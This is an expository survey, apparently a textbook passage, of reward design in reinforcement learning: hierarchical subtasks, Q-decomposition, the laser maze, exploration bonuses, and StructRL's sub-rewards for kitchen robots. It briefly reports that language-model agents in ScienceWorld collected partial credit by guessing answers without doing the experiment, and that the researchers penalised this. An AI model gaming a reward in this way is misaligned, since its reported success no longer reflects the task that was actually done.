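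Suppose the robot stands two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one. Exit takes the lower door because it is nearer, but the robot then needs six moves in the next room, for a total of eight. The route through the upper door takes six moves, four in the first room and two in the next. The learned policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal, because the same hierarchy also allows a policy that always uses the upper door. Further training would not help, since Exit has already learned its subtask perfectly.

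The designer can correct this with a pseudo-reward, an extra reward that a subtask receives during learning for ending in a particular state. If Exit receives −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one, its totals become −6 and −8, and it chooses the upper door. Like a good potential in potential-based shaping, the pseudo-reward gives the learner information about the rest of the task. But the designer has to know how much each exit is worth. Dietterich describes an algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses of these values and corrects them. It eventually finds a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the subtasks repeatedly and may be no faster than learning the undivided task.

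In his experiments, Dietterich gave 0 for ending in a goal state and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending anywhere else. This worked well on his problems, though it rewards good and bad doors equally if both count as goals. He also found it easy to define the goals wrongly. If the robot can also move west, a designer might define the subtask for the right room as complete when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the left room, leaves that room again, and continues for ever. Like the bicycle that rode in circles, the robot is following the rewards it was given.

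Recursive optimality still has a practical advantage because the agent can learn a subtask without knowing what comes afterwards, so the taxi can use Navigate for both halves of the job. The taxi also avoids the problem of the two doors because each trip has only one possible end point. In *A Compact, Hierarchical Q-Function Decomposition*, Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006) looked for a compromise for tasks with several exits. They found that a subtask needs exit values only for the variables that it affects and that matter to the larger task, such as the robot's position in the two-room example.

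*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2024) describes an agent that also learns the order of its subtasks. In one task, the agent earns a reward only if it arrives at an office after collecting coffee and mail. A low-level learner receives 1 point for completing its current subtask, and a high-level learner uses the task reward to learn which subtask to choose next. The designer only has to list the possible subtasks. The method outperformed earlier ones on the more difficult tasks. However, the low-level learner's reward still doesn't favour a coffee machine that is further away but on the way to the office.

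### Several learners and one arbiter

The taxi works on one subtask at a time, but in other tasks several components matter at once, such as collecting fruit while avoiding ghosts. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposes a method for such tasks. Several learners each have their own reward function and estimate the value of every available action. An arbiter adds up the learners' values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

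Adding the values is correct as long as all the learners evaluate the same policy. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) derives this from the rule that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. For the post office robot that stamps forms at steps 4, 8 and 12, the three sub-rewards are worth 0.243, 0.159 and 0.105 at the start. Their sum, 0.507, is the return a single learner would calculate.

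The sum is wrong if each learner evaluates its own policy. Q-learning calculates an action's value on the assumption that the best next action will follow. For a learner trained only on its own sub-reward, this is the best action for that sub-reward, although the arbiter may choose a different one. According to *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Russell and Zimdars called this mistake the "illusion of control".

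Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example. An agent stands between two goals, each one step away. The left goal is worth 1 to one learner and the right goal is worth 1 to the other. Reaching either goal ends the episode, and the agent can also wait. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Action | Left learner | Right learner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
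| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, if each learner assumes that the agent will go to its own goal next | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Wait, if the agent will in fact go left next | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Separate Q-learners produce the value of 1.8 for waiting because each learner's estimate assumes that the agent will reach that learner's goal one step later. The agent cannot reach both goals, but the arbiter still chooses to wait. The values are the same on the next step, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing.

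Like the donkey in the old story that starves because it cannot choose between food and water, the agent reaches neither goal. It waits because its estimates rank waiting well above both goals, so a random tie-break would not help. Making one goal somewhat more valuable would not help either. If the goals are worth r₁ and r₂, waiting appears to be worth 0.9(r₁ + r₂), which is more than either goal unless one is worth at least nine times as much as the other.

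In general, separate Q-learners replace the best sum by a sum of separate bests:

Σⱼ max Qⱼ(s′, a′) ≥ max Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′)

Here j stands for a learner, and each maximum is over the next actions a′. The two sides are equal only if the same action is best for all the learners. Otherwise the left side is too high, and it tends to be highest in states where the learners disagree.

### Learning from the action that the arbiter chooses

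Russell and Zimdars found that the agent as a whole learns an optimal policy if each learner uses Sarsa instead of Q-learning. Sarsa uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes. The arbiter chooses that action, so all the learners evaluate the same policy.

The waiting agent shows how this corrects the estimates. Suppose both learners start with the wrong value of 0.9 for waiting and replace their old estimates completely at each update. While the arbiter keeps waiting, each estimate falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, then to about 0.73, and the sum falls from 1.8 to 1.62, 1.46, 1.31, 1.18, 1.06 and finally 0.96. After this sixth update, the sum is below 1, so the arbiter goes to one of the goals. If it goes left, then the next time the agent tries waiting, the left learner's estimate becomes 0.9 and the right learner's becomes 0, which gives the correct sum of 0.9.

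Laroche and colleagues proved that if every learner observes the full state and uses the arbiter's best next action, the separate updates add up to the Q-learning update of a single learner with the total reward. The separate learners then learn no faster than a single learner would. They can still help people understand the agent. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023), for example, a robot learns separate values for each sub-reward, and these show why it prefers one action to another.

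To learn faster, each learner has to ignore most of the state. But a learner that lacks the others' information cannot fully predict the arbiter's choices, and Laroche and colleagues note that its estimates may then never stabilize. A designer may therefore have to give up the guarantee of stable estimates to get faster learning, although Russell and Zimdars describe some cases where much smaller state descriptions are enough.

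### Pac-Boy and Ms. Pac-Man

Laroche and colleagues tested the options on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The agent moves through a maze with 76 positions, earns 1 point for each fruit, and loses 10 when it touches one of two ghosts. The full game has about 10²⁸ states. The researchers gave each fruit location its own learner, which observes only the agent's position and so has 76 states. Each ghost also has a learner, which observes the positions of both the agent and that ghost and so has 5,776 states.

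The illusion of control can trap this agent even though eating a fruit does not end the episode. Suppose the agent stands next to a wall, with three fruits two moves away in the other three directions. With γ = 0.9, walking into the wall appears to be worth 3γ² = 2.43. Moving towards a fruit appears to be worth only γ + 2γ³ ≈ 2.36, because it takes the agent further from the other two, so the agent keeps walking into the wall. This cannot happen in tasks where no action is worse for any learner than losing a turn, such as some scheduling problems. It is common in mazes, where moving towards one target often means moving away from another.

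Separate Q-learners did very badly with γ = 0.9 but scored highest of all the methods with γ = 0.4. In this maze, the agent cannot get stuck if γ is at most 0.5. Learners that used the arbiter's actions scored nearly as high with γ = 0.9. Two versions of a standard deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to learn a single set of values, stopped improving at about 20 points, out of a possible average of 37.5.

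But a low γ makes distant rewards very small. With γ = 0.4, a fruit ten steps away is worth about 0.0003. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the learners that used the arbiter's actions with γ = 0.9 did better than the separate Q-learners with γ = 0.4, even with a hundred times the noise variance. Combining ghost learners that assumed future control with fruit learners that followed the arbiter also worked very well. A ghost learner only avoids a ghost, so it has no goal that could lead it to hold the agent back.

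Many of the same researchers had more success with the full game. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network with a separate output, or head, for each component of the reward. The summed values would generally not lead to an optimal policy, but the researchers accepted this because the separate values are much easier to learn. They reported above-human performance on Ms. Pac-Man, then one of the hard games in the standard Atari benchmark, with more than 150 objects on the screen. However, the designers chose the components and supplied the positions of the objects, which they had extracted from the screen.

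In a smaller test, van Seijen and colleagues compared separate heads with DQN, using the same network for both. The agent had to collect five fruits on a 10-by-10 grid, and the separate heads learned clearly better. They did best when each head estimated the value of moving at random from then on. All the heads then evaluate the same policy, so their values add up correctly.

### Separate advantages for language model agents

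Many newer systems adjust the policy directly with advantages, which designers can also split. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes a robot learner that estimates a separate value and advantage for each component of the reward, calculates a policy update from each advantage, and adds the updates together. The separate estimates all refer to the same behaviour because there is only one policy.

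Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, apply a similar idea to language model agents. They begin with two attempts at an experiment in ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation, that both score 0.4. One agent failed to collect the necessary objects, while the other collected them but misread the result. GRPO, the algorithm with group normalisation, gives every token in both attempts the same advantage. If that advantage is negative, the second agent becomes less likely to collect objects correctly.

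In their method, the designer lists the subtasks of each task and gives them weights that add up to 1. After each attempt, the model grades itself from 1 to 5 on every subtask and names the turn that decided how that subtask went. The algorithm then divides the reward in proportion to the grades, with a grade of 1 counting as zero. If attempt i has the reward Rᵢ and the grade gᵢₖ on subtask k, the share for that subtask is

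rᵢₖ = Rᵢ × (gᵢₖ − 1) / Σⱼ (gᵢⱼ − 1)

If all the grades are 1, every subtask gets an equal share. The advantage for a subtask is its share minus the group's average share for that subtask.

Suppose the first agent gets a 2 for collecting objects and a 4 for interpreting results, and the second gets a 4 and a 2. The first agent's shares are 0.1 and 0.3, the second agent's are 0.3 and 0.1, and the average for each subtask is 0.2. The second agent has an advantage of 0.1 for collecting and −0.1 for interpreting. The algorithm multiplies these advantages by the subtask weights and concentrates each on the tokens around the decisive turn. It then divides all the results by a single standard deviation for the whole batch, whereas some methods that use several criteria normalise each criterion separately. Training on these values makes the agent more likely to collect objects and less likely to misread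 the result.

The position of the decisive turns matters a great deal here. With equal weights, each agent's two advantages add up to zero, which is also what GRPO would calculate from the total rewards. This match holds in general because the shares always add up to the full reward. With equal weights, the method therefore differs from GRPO mainly in where it places the credit.

Because the total is fixed, the model also cannot raise its reward by giving itself high grades. But if an attempt earns nothing, all its shares are zero, however well it did on some subtasks. A group in which every attempt earns nothing therefore still has no differences to learn from. Terzolo and colleagues deal with this partly by having the model reflect on some of its worst attempts and retry from the step where it went wrong. The new attempts join the group, and the model also trains directly on the successful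 ones.

They trained a language model with four billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on four benchmarks and compared the results with GRPO:

| Benchmark | Task | Relative gain in reward | Change in time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | Science experiments, up to 30 turns, partial credit | 26.7% ± 4.8% | −11% |
| FrozenLake | Crossing a grid with holes, up to 10 turns, terminal reward only | 11.7% ± 3.8% | +139% |
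| HotpotQA | Answering questions with a search tool, up to 5 turns | 1.9% ± 5.1% | +126% |
| DeepResearch | Writing researched answers with four tools, up to 10 turns | 0.7% ± 1.7% | +64% |

Scores rose by 11.5 points on ScienceWorld and 9.8 on FrozenLake, while the changes on HotpotQA and DeepResearch were within the range of chance. Terzolo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how much the subtasks differ within an attempt. In ScienceWorld, the decisive turn for breaking down the goal came at about turn 2 on average, while those for scientific reasoning and for keeping track of changes came at about turns 11 to 13. The agent also often did well on one subtask and badly on another. In HotpotQA and DeepResearch, the subtasks mostly succeeded or failed together, so there was little to gain from treating them separately.

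These figures measure the whole method, including the retries and the extra training on them, so they do not show how much the separate advantages contribute. A second baseline, with retries but ordinary GRPO advantages, would be a fairer test of their contribution. The margins of error reflect only the choice of test problems, and another training run might give a different result. The researchers also reported the best score from each run. They compared the methods after equal numbers of training steps, although on three of the benchmarks each step took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long with the new method.

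Writing the list of subtasks took several attempts for each benchmark. Terzolo and colleagues recommend sequential stages, such as planning a search and then extracting evidence. When the subtasks were general skills such as "reasoning" and "tool use", the model tended to name the same turn for all of them, so separating them lost its effect. The designer also has to choose the weights, which are fixed.

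Dividing a faulty reward does not correct it. On ScienceWorld tasks such as testing whether an object conducts electricity, the simulator gives partial credit for classifying the object, so an agent can pick an answer, put the object in the corresponding box and collect much of the score without carrying out the experiment. To discourage this, the researchers cut the reward to a quarter when an agent scored at least half the points on such a task without performing any experimental action. They also halved the reward if an agent earned some early credit and then made no further progress.

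## A laser maze in which essential steps earn nothing

The designers in the previous examples knew which parts of the task mattered and rewarded each one. In other tasks, agents earn many small rewards but none for the steps that the rest of the task depends on. *Laser Learning Environment* (Molinghen, Avalos and colleagues, 2024) describes a maze of this kind, in which agents have to shield one another from laser beams but earn nothing for doing so.

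### Four agents and three lasers

Agents of different colours move on a grid and have to reach exits. An agent that enters a laser beam of another colour dies, which ends the episode. An agent of the beam's colour can safely block it so that the others can pass behind. The agents share one reward. They earn 1 point for each gem they collect, 1 for each agent that reaches an exit, and 1 more when all of them are out. They lose 1 point for each agent that dies.

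The researchers concentrated on a map with four agents, three lasers and four gems, where the highest possible score is 9. The red agent must block the red laser until the other three have crossed, and the yellow agent must then block the yellow laser for everyone. A perfect episode takes about 30 steps, well below the limit of 78.

None of the three algorithms tested ever got more than half of the agents out. Under the best policy, the team collected all four gems, and the red and yellow agents blocked beams for each other and left. The agents could therefore learn to cooperate without being rewarded for it. The green and blue agents stayed behind, so the score was 6. If the red and yellow agents had waited for them, the team could have earned 3 more points, but only after the green and blue agents had also passed the lasers.

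Passing rewards back faster made the results worse. Molinghen and colleagues tried 3-step returns, which carry a reward back over three steps at once, and prioritised replay, which trains more often on experiences the agent predicted badly. They suspect that both methods amplified the penalty for dying. An agent that explores near a beam often dies and usually receives no other reward there, so it learns to avoid lasers.

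### Reward density and bottlenecks

Molinghen and Lenaerts describe a task as a graph in which every state is a point and every possible transition is an arrow with a reward attached. They define three terms:

- Reward density is the share of transitions that give more than the base reward. Rewards are sparse if it is above zero but much smaller than 1, with no fixed threshold.
- A bottleneck is a smallest set of transitions whose removal would cut every path from the starting states to the goal states. If two rooms share a single door, the step through the door is a bottleneck.
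- A bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its transitions gives more than the base reward.

The definition of a bottleneck does not fit every case well. In a corridor one square wide, every step forward is a bottleneck, although none completes a subtask. A laser crossing can happen with the other agents in many different positions, so it covers many transitions, and a smaller set elsewhere in the graph may count as the bottleneck instead.

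Molinghen and Lenaerts used a 5-by-5 grid with one exit to show that reward density is a poor measure of difficulty. Three of the grid's 101 transitions lead to the exit, and only those give a reward. They removed up to four of the unrewarded transitions and let an agent move at random for 200,000 steps on each version, with episodes of at most 12, 13 or 14 steps. Each removal raised the density, because the three rewarded transitions became a larger share of the total, but the agent reached the exit less often.

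The density rose only from 3/101 ≈ 0.030 to 3/97 ≈ 0.031. The result is a counterexample to the idea that density ranks tasks by difficulty, but it does not show that denser rewards generally make tasks harder. Removing four moves that lead away from the exit would have raised the density by the same amount and probably made the exit easier to find.

### Five algorithms on the same map

Molinghen and Lenaerts then trained five algorithms on the map with four agents, each for 4 million steps with 16 random seeds. VDN, QMIX and QPLEX estimate a value for each agent and combine these into a value for the team. HAVEN and MASER look for subgoals. HAVEN has a high-level policy that assigns subgoals to the agents, while MASER picks out past states with a high expected return and gives the agents an extra reward for reaching them. Neither HAVEN nor MASER did better than VDN.

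The researchers next removed the zero-incentive dynamics by using potential-based shaping to reward each agent for crossing the lasers. All five algorithms then completed the task. Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that HAVEN and MASER can only use subgoals that already earn a reward. This is especially plausible for MASER, since a crossing that has never led to a reward doesn't have a high expected return. But with these added rewards, the ordinary algorithms solved the task too.

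In the shaped version, each agent also received information about how long ago it had crossed each laser. This information may account for part of the improvement.

### The same reward, a few steps later

Molinghen and Lenaerts tested the effect of reward timing on a smaller map with two lasers. The team of agents received an extra reward the first time each agent crossed each laser, either immediately or after a delay of one to four steps. The potential Φ was minus the number of crossings still to be rewarded, so with two agents it would start at −4 and rise to 0. With γ = 0.95, the shaping reward would then be 0.95 × (−3) + 4 = 1.15 for the first rewarded crossing and 0.95 × (−4) + 4 = 0.20 for each step before it.

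When an episode ran out of time, the team received any rewards still due, so reward density was the same for every delay. The researchers trained VDN for 300,000 steps with 30 seeds per setting. With immediate rewards, the agents learned a good policy much faster than without shaping, and the shorter the delay, the better the policy.

Discounting explains little of this, because a delay of four steps reduces the value of a reward by only about 19 percent. The main cause is probably credit assignment. An immediate reward raises the estimated value of crossing in a single update, whereas a reward four steps later first raises the value of whatever the agents are doing by then, such as standing still or turning back. Updates then have to pass this value back through four more transitions, which differ from one episode to the next. Two agents with five actions each have up to 25 joint actions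 per step, so up to 25⁴ = 390,625 sequences in four steps. The network has to learn that the reward follows the crossing whichever sequence the agents choose.

The agents could also see how many steps had passed since each crossing, so they could tell that a reward was due. Without this information, the delay would probably have done more harm. The experiment covers one algorithm and one small map, but such delays are realistic. For example, Molinghen and Lenaerts mention subtasks that a person has to check before the agent gets its reward. Sub-rewards can also come too early, before the agent has finished a component.

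### One agent leaves and the other stays

Results from a few hand-made maps might depend on details of those maps, so Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) generated thousands of random maps in *Certifying cooperation*. Each map was a 5-by-5 grid with two agents, one laser and no gems. They used a logic solver to separate the maps that both agents can leave without help from those where one agent has to block the laser for the other.

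The researchers trained five algorithms for a million steps on 500 maps of one kind and tested them on 500 new maps of the same kind. Both agents got out in 70.2 percent of episodes on average when neither needed help, but in 0.1 percent when one had to help the other. No algorithm exceeded 0.4 percent on maps that required help, however many maps it trained on.

The reward for each exit works as a sub-reward, and the agents learned to collect it. With MAPPO, the algorithm that got the most agents out of the harder maps, exactly one agent got out in 86.7 percent of episodes. Across all the algorithms, the agent left behind was still alive at the end in nine out of ten of these episodes. A designer who saw only that 43.6 percent of MAPPO's agents reached an exit could easily think the team was solving nearly half of the maps.

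The researchers also chose each algorithm's settings based on the share of agents that got out, because complete successes were too rare to guide the choice. The experiment does not show whether the remaining problem is too little training, poor exploration or poor credit assignment.

### Finding bottlenecks automatically

Molinghen and Lenaerts already knew the crossings mattered, so they could reward them. A designer without this knowledge might let a program search for bottlenecks in the graph of states the agents have visited. When the researchers tried this on a simple map, the program identified the bottleneck clearly with one agent and less clearly with two, but missed it with three. The computing time also grew exponentially with the number of agents. Other methods look for states that successful attempts have in common, so they need some successful attempts to begin with.

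### Exploration bonuses

An exploration bonus rewards the agent for novelty and needs no list of subtasks. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the usual formula:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

A simple bonus is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of earlier visits to the same state. It is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. In large tasks, where agents rarely see exactly the same state twice, designers often measure novelty by a neural network's prediction error instead.

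Random network distillation, a bonus of the second type, did about as well in the laser maze as no bonus. According to *Laser Learning Environment*, three of the four agents very occasionally got out. One likely reason the bonus made so little difference is that the agents can keep finding new arrangements without ever crossing a laser. Ignoring walls, four agents can stand in about 570 million different arrangements on a grid of 12 by 13 squares.

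Designers also have to choose β, usually by hand, and *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its value can strongly affect learning. The bonus shrinks as states become familiar, so the policy has to adapt to a changing reward. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as inherently inefficient and proposes exploring with a tree search instead. Some bonuses reward pointless behaviour. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), an agent earns more by keeping a random display running than by making an informative inspection, although it already knows the display's odds and learns nothing from watching it.

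Bonuses can still work well on unrewarded steps. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) shows this with an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends the agent back, so it has to discover the path by trial and error and remember it. The bonus rewards observations unlike those earlier in the same episode. The table gives average success rates over ten seeds for RetNet, one of the networks with memory that the paper tests.

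| Task reward | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for success | 16% | 56% |
| Also a small penalty for each step off the path | 0% | 55% |
| Also 0.1 for progress along the path | 75% | 61% |
| Also a tiny reward for re-entering known squares | 7% | 55% |

The researchers matched the last two rewards in density, but one teaches the agent the path and the other teaches it to stay on known squares. The reward for known squares was also 128 times smaller, so that it would not change the optimal policy. This bonus helped when the task reward gave no information about the path and hurt when it did. Its effect also depended on the network's memory, as another network, a GRU, improved only from 14 to 18 percent and a network without memory fell from 6 percent to zero.

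Exploration is easier here than in the laser maze because each new square on the path is also a step towards the goal. However, Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that their bonuses are not potential-based, so they may change the optimal policy.

### Hindsight relabelling

Hindsight relabelling treats a failed attempt as a success at a different goal. The agent receives a goal as part of its input, such as a square to reach. If it ends up on another square, the algorithm stores the attempt again with that square as the goal. *GCHR* (2025) explains that the new goal for any step can be anything the agent achieved later in the same attempt.

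According to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), the most common version, Hindsight Experience Replay, requires a binary reward for each goal and a known function that maps each state to the goal it achieves. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as a goal. If the goal is the complete state, a robot that moves a cube to the right place also has to match details such as its arm's speed and its gripper's position. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) found that goals limited to the relevant details gave better average results with every learning algorithm tested, but made almost no difference in a simple maze with few irrelevant details.

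Relabelling has a more basic limit at a bottleneck. As *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) points out, the agent learns only about goals on paths it has taken. If the green agent never gets past the red laser, all its relabelled goals are on the near side. The red agent could learn to stand in the beam, since it sometimes ends up there by chance, but nothing would mark this as more useful than standing anywhere else.

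Dividing the task between a high-level and a low-level policy does not necessarily help. According to *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025), relabelling in such agents can spread the credit for success over too many high-level decisions, which often makes the agents fail on long tasks.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies relabelling to a robot policy that follows written instructions. When the policy cannot yet solve a task, the method trains it on the tasks that its failed attempts did accomplish, so that the progress carries over. At a bottleneck, this can help only if the failed attempts already contain a useful part of the solution.

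### Learned shaping rewards

An algorithm can also learn a shaping reward from the agent's own attempts. Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, rank the attempts by their task reward and train a network to give every step a reward that reproduces this ranking. If the network's rewards add up to Rᵢ for attempt i and Rⱼ for attempt j, the estimated probability that i is the better attempt is

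exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

If the network's rewards total 2 for one attempt and 1 for another, the first attempt's probability is about 0.73. Training raises the probability of whichever attempt earned more under the original rewards, and the agent then learns from the network's rewards instead. The researchers proved that two rewards that rank all possible attempts in the same order have the same optimal policies, provided that actions have no random effects. The network is trained on only some of the possible attempts, so the guarantee does not strictly hold.

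They tested the method on six simulated walking, running and swimming tasks in which the agent received its accumulated reward only every 20 steps. An agent using the method learned faster in all six than one trained on the delayed rewards, and in five it did about as well as an agent with immediate rewards, or better. The delay is much longer than the four steps that caused trouble in the laser maze, but even clumsy attempts at walking earn slightly different rewards, so the network has differences to learn from.

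These differences are missing at an unrewarded bottleneck. If one team crosses a laser and another does not, and both then earn the same, the ranking does not distinguish the two attempts. In the laser maze, the network would mainly learn to reward gems and single exits, which already earn points. Other methods learn a shaping reward from demonstrations or from people's preferences between attempts. A person can prefer the attempt with the crossing even if both scored the same, but this again requires someone who knows which steps are essential.

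## Kitchen robots rewarded for few or many subtasks

The shaping rewards in the laser maze worked because the researchers already knew that crossing a laser mattered. For everyday tasks, a language model can often supply this kind of knowledge. Given the command to put leftovers away, it can list the necessary steps in as much detail as a designer wants, down to the closing of the robot's fingers. The designer then has to decide how many of these steps should earn a reward. StructRL, a method for training robots from September 2026, tested this by training the same robot with eight different numbers of sub-rewards.

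### Long tasks in simulated kitchens

StructRL starts from a vision-language-action model, either GR00T-N1.5 or π0.5. This kind of model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written command and outputs movements. People first steer a robot through each task by remote control, and the model learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then improves the model through practice.

Most of the practice took place in simulated kitchens. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) models many of these on real American homes and defines 365 tasks for a robot arm on a wheeled base. The StructRL experiments use 16 of these tasks, such as loading a dishwasher or boiling a kettle. The shortest of the 16 have two subtasks and the longest has 15.

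Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. A robot that completes each subtask 90 percent of the time would finish 81 percent of tasks with two subtasks, but only 21 percent of tasks with fifteen. When Nasiriany and colleagues trained GR00T-N1.5 by imitation on longer and longer tasks, its success rate fell from 24.5 percent on tasks with two or three stages to 4.3 percent on tasks with six or more. With a terminal reward, an attempt that fails at the last subtask gets the same zero reward as one that fails at the first.

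### From a written command to sub-rewards

Before training, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8 by default) receives the written command and a set of instructions. It receives no demonstrations and no information about what the simulator can measure. The model arranges the subtasks in stages. The robot must complete each stage before starting the next, but it can do the subtasks within a stage in any order. Each subtask has to be a single event that a program can check, in a fixed form such as "grasp" followed by an object.

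A program then turns each subtask into a yes-or-no test of the simulator's state. The test for placing chicken in a bowl, for example, is true when the bowl contains the chicken or the chicken rests on it. The developers discard a subtask if:

- they have no suitable test for it
- its test is already true at the start, or does not reliably indicate progress
- they cannot time it reliably in the 100 human demonstrations of the task
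- it duplicates another subtask

This leaves 38 subtasks for the 16 tasks, or about 2.4 per task.

During training, the robot earns a sub-reward the first time it completes a subtask, provided that it has completed everything in the earlier stages. The amount depends on its speed:

sub-reward = β / (1 + T / T_d)

T is the time since the robot last earned a sub-reward, or since the start of the attempt. T_d is the average time people took for the subtask in the demonstrations, and β sets the overall size. The unit of time is the action chunk, a short block of movement that the model outputs together. For GR00T-N1.5, a chunk lasts 16 simulator steps. The robot also earns a terminal reward of 2.0 when the whole task succeeds.

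With β = 0.6, the robot receives a reward of 0.3 for completing a subtask at the demonstrators' pace, 0.4 for completing it twice as fast, and 0.2 for completing it half as fast.

In one of the tasks, the robot has to put a piece of chicken and a vegetable into a bowl and then put the bowl in the fridge. The two foods form the first stage, and the fridge forms the second. The times in this example are invented:

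| Subtask | Demonstrators' time | Robot's time | Sub-reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken in bowl | 10 chunks | 10 chunks | 0.30 |
| Vegetable in bowl | 10 chunks | 20 chunks | 0.20 |
| Bowl in fridge | 20 chunks | 10 chunks | 0.40 |

The sub-rewards add up to 0.90, and the terminal reward brings the total to 2.90. If the robot puts the bowl in the fridge with the chicken but not the vegetable, it earns 0.30 for the chicken and nothing for the fridge.

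In some tasks, the subtasks have no fixed order. When the robot packs two identical lunches, the default list contains one subtask for each complete lunch box, and the robot can start with either. A finer list contains eight subtasks, grasping and packing each of the two vegetables and two pieces of meat. Since the robot is rewarded only once for each subtask, it cannot collect endless rewards by packing and unpacking the same item, as the bicycle did by riding in circles.

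### Most of the gain came from plain sub-rewards

The developers added the parts of StructRL one at a time to GR00T-N1.5. They tested the resulting models on RoboCasa365 and on LIBERO-Long, an easier benchmark with ten tasks.

| Reward | Success on RoboCasa365 | Success on LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward only | 41.3% | 91.2% |
| Fixed sub-rewards in any order | 47.4% | 94.7% |
| Larger sub-rewards for faster completion | 47.9% | 95.9% |
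| Sub-rewards only after earlier stages | 49.2% | 96.4% |

Each row keeps the additions of the rows above it, except that the third row replaces the fixed amounts. Imitation alone gave a success rate of 38.2 percent on RoboCasa365, so practice with only a terminal reward helped little. The full method also worked with π0.5, but the gain was smaller. Its success rate was 44.8 percent, compared with 41.9 percent for the best other reinforcement learning method.

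Plain sub-rewards account for 6.1 of the 7.9 points gained on RoboCasa365. Repeated tests of the same robot typically differ by about a point, so the separate contributions of speed and order are uncertain.

Rewarding speed can lower the success rate if the expected times are wrong. When the developers replaced the demonstrators' times with an equal share of the time limit for each subtask, the success rate fell to 43.1 percent, compared with 47.4 percent for fixed sub-rewards. StructRL therefore depends on human demonstrations for its rewards as well as for the initial imitation.

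### From one sub-reward to fifty-two

To vary the number of sub-rewards, the developers relaxed their rules for discarding subtasks and had the language model divide each task into smaller and smaller subtasks. They trained a separate copy of GR00T-N1.5 at each level of division. The middle column describes what earned a sub-reward in the leftovers task.

| Average subtasks per task | Sub-rewards in the leftovers task | Success rate |
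|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 40.2% |
| 1 | Chicken in bowl | 45.9% |
| About 2.4 | Both foods in bowl, bowl in fridge | 49.1% |
| 5 | Also grasping each food and the bowl | 50.4% |
| 10 | Also approaching, lifting and carrying | 46.6% |
| 14 | Also closing the gripper and reaching a point above the bowl | 44.1% |
| 29 | Five or six checks for each grasp and placement | 43.6% |
| 52 | Ten or eleven checks for each grasp and placement | 37.6% |

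A single sub-reward per task provided more than half of the largest gain. The difference between 2.4 and 5 subtasks is too small to say which is better. With 52 subtasks, the robot did worse than with a terminal reward alone, and about as well as before any reinforcement learning.

The success rate rose and then fell for short, medium and long tasks alike. The table groups the tasks by their time limit in simulator steps.

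| Time limit | No sub-rewards | 5 subtasks | 52 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1,000 steps | 60.3% | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| 1,000–1,400 steps | 52.3% | 62.0% | 45.0% |
| 1,400–2,900 steps | 25.1% | 37.3% | 26.9% |

The developers conclude that dividing tasks very finely does more harm as tasks get longer, because the two longer groups lost 27 and 28 percent of their best success rate, while the shortest lost 18 percent. But sub-rewards had also helped the longest tasks most, so those tasks had a larger gain to lose. Compared with using no sub-rewards, using 52 subtasks lowered success on the short and medium tasks and raised it slightly on the longest ones.

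### Signals that come too early and totals that grow too large

With more subtasks, the robot earns rewards earlier in each movement and can earn more in total. The developers tested these effects separately.

For the first test, the developers kept the list with an average of five subtasks but changed when the robot received the sub-rewards. When delivering a straw, for example, the robot normally received a sub-reward for completing the grasp. In the altered version, it received the same sub-reward earlier in the grasping movement. They moved 78 of the 80 signals in this way, by an average of 3.1 chunks, or about 50 simulator steps. The success rate fell from 50.4 to 47.4 percent.

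Late sub-rewards slowed learning in the laser maze. An early sub-reward is easy to connect to an action, but that action may be the wrong one. A robot can reach for a straw and still fail to pick it up, so a reward for reaching is a weaker sign that the task is going well.

In the second test, the developers kept all the signals from the 14-subtask setting but capped the total the robot could earn from them. The success rate rose from 44.1 to 47.7 percent, closing more than half of the gap to the best result.

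Under the formula, each subtask completed at the demonstrators' pace adds 0.3 to the reward. Five subtasks therefore add 1.5 and fourteen add 4.2, while the terminal reward stays at 2.0. A robot that completes every subtask but fails the task receives 43 percent of the full reward with five subtasks and 68 percent with fourteen. The subtask rewards for an individual task can exceed the terminal reward even when the average across tasks does not. For example, when tasks have five subtasks on average, packing two lunches has eight, which add 2.4.

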